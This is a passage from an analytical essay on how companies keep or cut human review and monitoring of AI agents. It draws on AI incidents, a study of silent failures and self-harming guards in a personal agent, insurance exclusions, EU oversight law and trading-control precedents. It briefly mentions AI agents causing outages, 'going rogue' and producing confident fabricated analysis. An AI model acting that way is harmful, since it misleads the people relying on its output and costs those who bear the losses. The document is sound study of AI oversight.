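Those engineers add slack only if their new jobs leave unscheduled time for unexpected problems. If managers fill their schedules with projects and deadlines, they may build valuable protections, but nobody will have time to look into a strange log entry. The move also lasts only until managers call the engineers back.

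| Case | What the company added | How long | Time, people or automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, after December 2025 | Peer review for production access, among other safeguards | No end date announced | People |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Two reviewers, documentation and automated rule checks | 90 days planned | All three |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Withdrawal of a model, then monitoring | Withdrawal ended when the model returned with monitoring | Time, then monitoring |
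| Anthropic, 2026 | Pause in some training environments; about 150 engineers reassigned | Most environments have resumed | Time and people |

In all four cases, the company restored some slack, which is evidence against the strongest version of the economic argument. The most expensive measures lasted the shortest time, or at least were planned to. The two laboratories ended all or most of their stoppages within the year, and Amazon set an end date for its two-person rule on the day the rule began. That pattern fits Rasmussen's argument, but it would also appear if each company had fixed the original problem and no longer needed the emergency measure. The sample is also biased, because all four cases reached the news and companies seldom announce that they changed nothing after a failure.

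### Guards that cause failures

Monitoring and automated checks cost less per action than people do, so companies will probably rely on them for most of the slack they restore. Wu (2026), an independent researcher, kept adding such guards to their own personal assistant agent and studied the system in *When Errors Become Narratives*. The agent carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results as chat messages. By June 2026, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks.

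Between April 9 and June 2, the system still had 22 silent failures, in which something was broken while every automated indicator looked normal. These failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one case, a malformed character corrupted a request to a model, and the error messages were saved in a store of notes. The next model processed them as news and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Each component had worked as designed, as in the accidents Perrow studied.

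Some of the guards caused new failures. A new daily job had never run because nobody had added it to the schedule, so Wu introduced a program that compared the intended jobs with the actual schedule and corrected any differences. A bug in this program repeatedly added a duplicate entry, and Wu counts three incidents from the guard before a new rule stopped audits from changing anything. In another case, a helper for retrying failed operations, written to fix one silent failure, stopped twenty scripts partway through without warning. Another 67 checks had reported success for months while running no code.

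Wu attributes this to the number of connections between parts. The parts that failed were simple, and the problems arose at the "seams" between them. Adding a guard to a system of ten parts can create up to ten new pairs that might interact badly, and tests cover only the combinations that somebody thought of.

Guards can still be worth adding. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the earlier checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two, while the guards added afterward would at least partly block 13 from happening again. The zero is weaker evidence against the earlier checks than it seems, because any failure they prevented would not have entered the sample. The estimate of 13 also comes from the system's own operators. But the difference makes sense, since people design a guard after an accident with that accident in mind.

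A person reading the assistant's messages noticed about 70 percent of the silent failures. Wu therefore set aside half an hour a week to read them as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did. This is a small example of protected reviewer time, but it may work less well elsewhere because Wu both owned the system and read its output with unusual care.

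The study covers one system for eight weeks. Claude helped build the system, investigate its failures and draft the paper, and no outsider checked how Wu and Claude classified the incidents. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about other companies, but the few clear examples of guards causing incidents are enough to show that added protection can backfire.

Wu responded with a rule that anyone who wants to add a mechanism must first try to retire an equivalent one. In the five weeks after its adoption, incidents became less frequent while the pace of new features stayed the same, although Wu warns that this may have other causes.

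The refund shop would face the same choice after a run of wrong payments caused by bad customer records. It could add a program that corrects each record automatically from the card company's ledger, but one bad ledger entry would then reach every later stage. A program that only lists the differences can't spread an error like this, though an employee needs time to read the list. The shop could also lower the amount the pipeline may pay without approval. This adds a rule but no new source of data, and it limits the loss whatever the cause. If Amazon is right about the misconfigured role, narrower permissions would have been a better response to the Cost Explorer disruption than another monitor, for the same reason.

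A company that adds a guard can test it by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. Wu does this with every new guard, and discovered the 67 empty checks when one such test failed to set off an alarm. The method also works for human reviewers. Before the 90 days ended, Amazon could have put some harmless but faulty changes into the review queue and counted how many the two reviewers and the automated safeguards each caught. It would then have known within weeks whether the safeguards were ready to replace the reviewers, without waiting for another outage.

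## Who pays for slack and who pays when it is missing

A company can plant faults in a review queue to learn how many errors its reviewers catch. Whether it then keeps the reviewers depends on how much an error costs and who pays for it.

### The break-even loss

Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, d the reduction in the chance of an error, L the loss from an error and s the share of that loss the firm bears itself. A firm that cares only about profit keeps a review step when

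c < d × L × s

The refund shop's approver prevents 40 errors in every 10,000 cases. If her review costs $6 a case, the shop spends $1,500 for each error she prevents, so the review saves money overall only if the average error costs more than that. If the shop bears just a third of each loss, the average error has to cost more than $4,500 before the shop itself saves money. If the average error costs between $1,500 and $4,500, the review saves more than it costs, but the shop has a reason to drop it because most of the savings go to other people.

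The shop's share of the loss depends on the kind of error. The shop loses money when a refund is too large, while the customer loses money when it is too small, unless she notices and complains. If one underpaid customer in three complains and gets her money, the shop bears a third of the losses from underpayment on average. A shop that follows its own interest will therefore check harder for overpayments than for underpayments.

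If the average wrong refund costs $40, reading every draft wastes money even if the shop bears the whole loss. Choosing which drafts to read lowers the cost of preventing each error. Reading the most doubtful fifth prevents 20 errors at a cost of $600 each, while reading the rest prevents another 20 at $2,400 each. A shop that loses $1,000 per error should therefore pay to have only the most doubtful fifth read. It could also have the approver read every refund above a certain amount, because L is larger for those refunds.

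Delay adds to the cost of review. If waiting for the approver costs the shop $2 in future profit per case, each review costs $8 in total, and the break-even loss rises from $1,500 to $2,000.

### Losses left to others

Perrow calls leaving accident costs to the public the "socialization of risk". His example in *Accidents, Normal* is a large reinsurance company that collected premiums in many countries. It found that it earned more by moving this money between currencies than by insuring property, so it hired more financial staff and employed fewer property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate each risk properly, and the company encouraged them to sign up overly risky properties because these brought in more premiums. Losses rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, while the public had to live with more fires and explosions.

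Perrow doesn't name the company or give any figures, so the story mainly illustrates a mechanism. The reinsurer paid claims on the properties that burned, but it still cut inspections because each additional policy brought in money that had nothing to do with safety. An agent pipeline can create the same incentive. A company that earns enough from handling more cases may accept additional errors even when it pays for most of them, and the people who bear the rest have no say in the decision.

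### AI-use targets and fewer reviewers

Amazon set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to employees quoted in the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). Some of these employees doubted that the tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of error. The target is mild, since a developer can meet it with one small request a week and still review everything. The company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests put far more direct pressure on review.

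Even a mild target can mislead managers. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan that a rise in throughput is very easy to measure, but the consequences of the extra code are not. A manager who sees a weekly adoption figure but no count of the hours spent on repairs will tend to overestimate the gain.

The people who make the repairs may also not be the ones who saved the time. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly in which nearly 30 percent of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. An engineer in London described junior and less technical staff using AI to build software that a much better-paid colleague later had to fix. These are impressions, and senior developers may simply notice more faults. But if one team gets credit for speed and another does the repairs, the company bears the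 whole loss and the first team bears only a small share of it.

Staff cuts can remove reviewers. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* cites the Financial Times' figure of more than 30,000 layoffs at Amazon since October 2025, and quotes an employee who said that work was piling up and the situation felt "untenable". Futurism remarks that Amazon seemed to want more human oversight with fewer people. Neither article reports how many of those who left had reviewed code, so the effect on review is unknown. But if ten reviewers are busy 80 percent of the time and two leave, the other eight have no free time. A new rule requiring a second signature would then cut the time they spend on each change.

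### A pause that depends on rivals

Competitors' speed affects slack even at a company that wants to keep it. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this with promises that depend on other developers. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay will end once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match their protections and to delay its work until it does.

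The main reason Anthropic (2026) gives is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The announcement also gives other reasons. The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, because Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but these results didn't establish that the models were dangerous. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. A company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest protections alone.

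In the break-even calculation, a developer that pauses bears most of the cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Anthropic also argues that a pause could increase the total risk if it left the field to careless rivals. That depends on whether the rivals would continue at full speed, slow down too or face new rules. Anthropic offers no estimate and says the situation had not yet arisen. It also says its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, which suggests that a costly promise can sometimes change what rivals do.

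The "significant lead" condition may rarely apply. If three developers are within a few months of one another, none of them has such a lead, so a promise like this one wouldn't require any of them to stop. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, though he thinks it better to say so openly than to break them quietly. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it did pause some training environments that year. But an employee who wants a pause that the policy doesn't require has to persuade her managers that it is worthwhile. Under the old policy, managers who wanted to continue had to provide the safeguards first.

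### Contracts and liability

Contracts can make a firm bear more of the loss from its errors, as GitLab's availability promises to customers do, but they often limit the firm's share too. Suppose the refund shop rents its pipeline for $2,000 a month, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one month's fee. If a faulty update causes $50,000 in wrong refunds, the supplier pays 4 percent of the loss. The shop pays the rest, although only the supplier could have tested the update before installing it.

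Courts and tribunals can hold a company responsible for what its software tells people. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how Air Canada had to honor a discount for bereaved travelers that its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was seeking more than $110 million from Google over a search summary that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as a result.

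AI Central's third case fits less well. Employees of the engineering firm Arup approved a transfer of £20 million after a video call with deepfake copies of their colleagues. AI Central says that no human decision caused any of these losses, but in this case the criminals were the ones using AI, and the step that failed was the employees' approval of the payment.

Liability gives companies the strongest reason to keep checks where a loss is large enough for someone to sue. A customer who gets $30 too little from a shop probably won't sue, and may never learn that a program made the mistake. Ten thousand such errors would cost customers $300,000 but might cost the shop almost nothing.

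### Insurance for AI losses

A company can pass its remaining share of the loss to an insurer. Until recently, many policies covered AI losses without mentioning AI, an arrangement insurers call silent coverage. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions policy could pay when faulty software harmed a client.

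In late 2025, the insurance analyst Sonal Madhok and the law professor Anat Lior predicted that policies would soon address AI explicitly, as Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders* (2026) reports. Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

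| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under products and completed-operations cover |

The definition of generative AI quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. That would include nearly every agent built on a language model.

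A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. Insurers may not use the exclusions they request, and AIG told regulators that it had no plans to apply the one it had proposed. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that many companies had lost their AI cover without realizing it. Her company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she stands to gain if the problem looks urgent.

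Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how existing wording applied to AI, and that only parts of the industry were discussing exclusions. Most cyber policies assume a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss while using access the company deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. The refund shop might therefore not be covered when its pipeline pays the wrong amount, because nobody has hacked anything and general liability policies aren't meant for simple payment mistakes either.

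Exclusions give a company more reason to keep its reviewers, because it bears the whole loss again, but only if it knows about the exclusions. Cover can have the opposite effect. Suppose an insurer pays two thirds of every loss and charges the same premium whether or not a person reviews the refunds. The shop then bears only a third of each loss, so review breaks even for the shop when an error costs $4,500 instead of $1,500. If an error costs $1,500, review saves the insurer an average of $4 a case. The insurer could pass that saving on as a discount, which would reduce the shop's cost of review from $6 to $2 a case and bring the break-even point back to $1,500.

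The insurer can offer such a discount only if it knows how well the review works. The AI risk specialist Armilla tests a client's models for vulnerabilities before covering them and assesses whether the client manages risk according to international standards. It avoids some uses altogether, including medical diagnostics. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that other insurers are adding questions about AI to their applications or limiting what they will pay. These practices could reward slack, but an insurer can learn little from a written standard about how closely a tired approver reads the 80th case of the day.

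Insurers also have little claims history, and they worry about simultaneous losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. An insurer with many clients on the same model therefore has more reason to value checks that don't depend on that model. A human approver may usually catch fewer errors than a second copy of the model, but approvers at a thousand companies are less likely than copies of the model to all make the same mistake at the same time.

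### Human oversight in EU law

Governments can require slack even when it is unprofitable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, and stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must normally each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

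Another article of the Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This covers much of what Passi and Singh ask for, including the power to halt an agent. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. A regulator could argue that an approver with ten seconds per decision can't oversee anything effectively, but would have to argue this case by case.

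The Act counts uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. An ordinary refund pipeline or coding agent usually wouldn't count, so Article 14 wouldn't protect most of the review steps discussed so far. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, also postponed the high-risk duties. They moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need were late. The delay leaves more time to write good standards, but companies are building pipelines in the meantime without having to meet them.

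### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is an older test of compulsory slack. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, investigated a failure at Knight Capital, which sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. In 2005, Knight had moved code in its order router, which broke a function that nobody was supposed to use, but Knight left the function in place. In late July 2012, it installed new code in the router incorrectly, and on August 1 some customer orders activated the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

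Knight had 212 customer orders to fill, but its router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. They gave the firm time to prevent the loss, but that time went unused, as it does in the overnight refund queue that nobody checks.

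The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and effective in 2011, already required firms like Knight to have safeguards. According to Mondaq, these included controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and limits on a firm's total credit and capital at risk. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* quotes the rule's purpose, which was to protect other traders and the market as well as the firm.

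Knight had no adequate control at the last point before its orders reached the market. A program that compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it could have stopped the excess orders. When Knight reviewed its safeguards, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

This case goes against the simplest version of the economic argument, because Knight bore an enormous loss itself. The $12 million fine was less than 3 percent of that loss. Knight evidently had a financial reason to install the comparison, but it probably failed to imagine the error or thought the chance was close to zero. In that case, even full liability gives a firm little reason to act. A rule that names a specific control can help because the firm doesn't have to predict the accident. Someone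 still has to verify that the control exists, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule more than a year after the loss.

### Whether the trading rules worked

The SEC enforced the rule again in 2016, when it fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for controls so loose that they failed to prevent at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so the limit would almost never stop an order.

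In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold shares gradually, and it had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader canceled the order. The trader had also received a pop-up with hundreds of warnings but could dismiss it without reading them all. British regulators fined Citigroup in 2024 for weaknesses in its trading controls. The hard limit prevented far more damage than the warnings did, and selling gradually gave the trader time to cancel the order.

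Such cases show that particular controls stopped particular errors. They can't show how much the American rule reduced the number of disasters, because losses like Knight's were rare before it. If the rule did nothing and such a loss occurred every ten years on average, there would be about a one in four chance of none in 14 years.

Trading halts are easier to judge because they are public. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, according to the joint report of the SEC and the futures regulator. The pause didn't cover the stock exchanges, and some shares traded at absurd prices for several more minutes. American regulators later introduced pauses for individual stocks.

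In March 2020, early in the pandemic, market-wide halts stopped US stock trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. Trading resumed each time without a breakdown, and prices never fell far enough to trigger a second halt that day. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. One common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. Halts can therefore work badly if people know the limit and can act before it is reached. The refund shop's error budget has a similar weakness, since a sales manager who sees it running out may push through doubtful refunds while the approvers are still away.

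### Where agents differ from trading programs

A stock exchange is a gateway that every order has to pass through, so regulators can require a control there and check the records afterward. A general-purpose agent may send an email, change a database and pay a supplier in the same task, using services that different companies run, and nobody can stop all of them at once.

Orders are also simple to check because each has a price and a quantity. A program can flag 4 million orders as too many to fill 212 customer orders without any information about why anyone wants the shares. A refund is harder to check because it can be a normal size, go to the right account and still be wrong because the parcel arrived. Knight's loss was obvious within the hour, while an underpaid customer may complain weeks later or never.

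The cost of stopping differs too. When a market closes for 15 minutes, all its traders stop together and can trade afterward, so none loses business to a faster rival. The shared pause solves the collective action problem that Anthropic describes. But if the refund shop alone holds its payments for an hour, its competitors don't have to wait.

The comparison works best at the payment stage, where the pipeline does pass through a gateway. The shop's bank could hold payments above an agreed daily total, as the market access rule requires brokers to hold back orders above their capital limits. The bank wouldn't need to understand the refunds or trust the shop's agents. If every bank had to apply such limits, a shop couldn't escape them by switching to a more lenient bank. The limits would cap the damage from a sudden run of large errors, but a steady series of $40 mistakes would stay below them.
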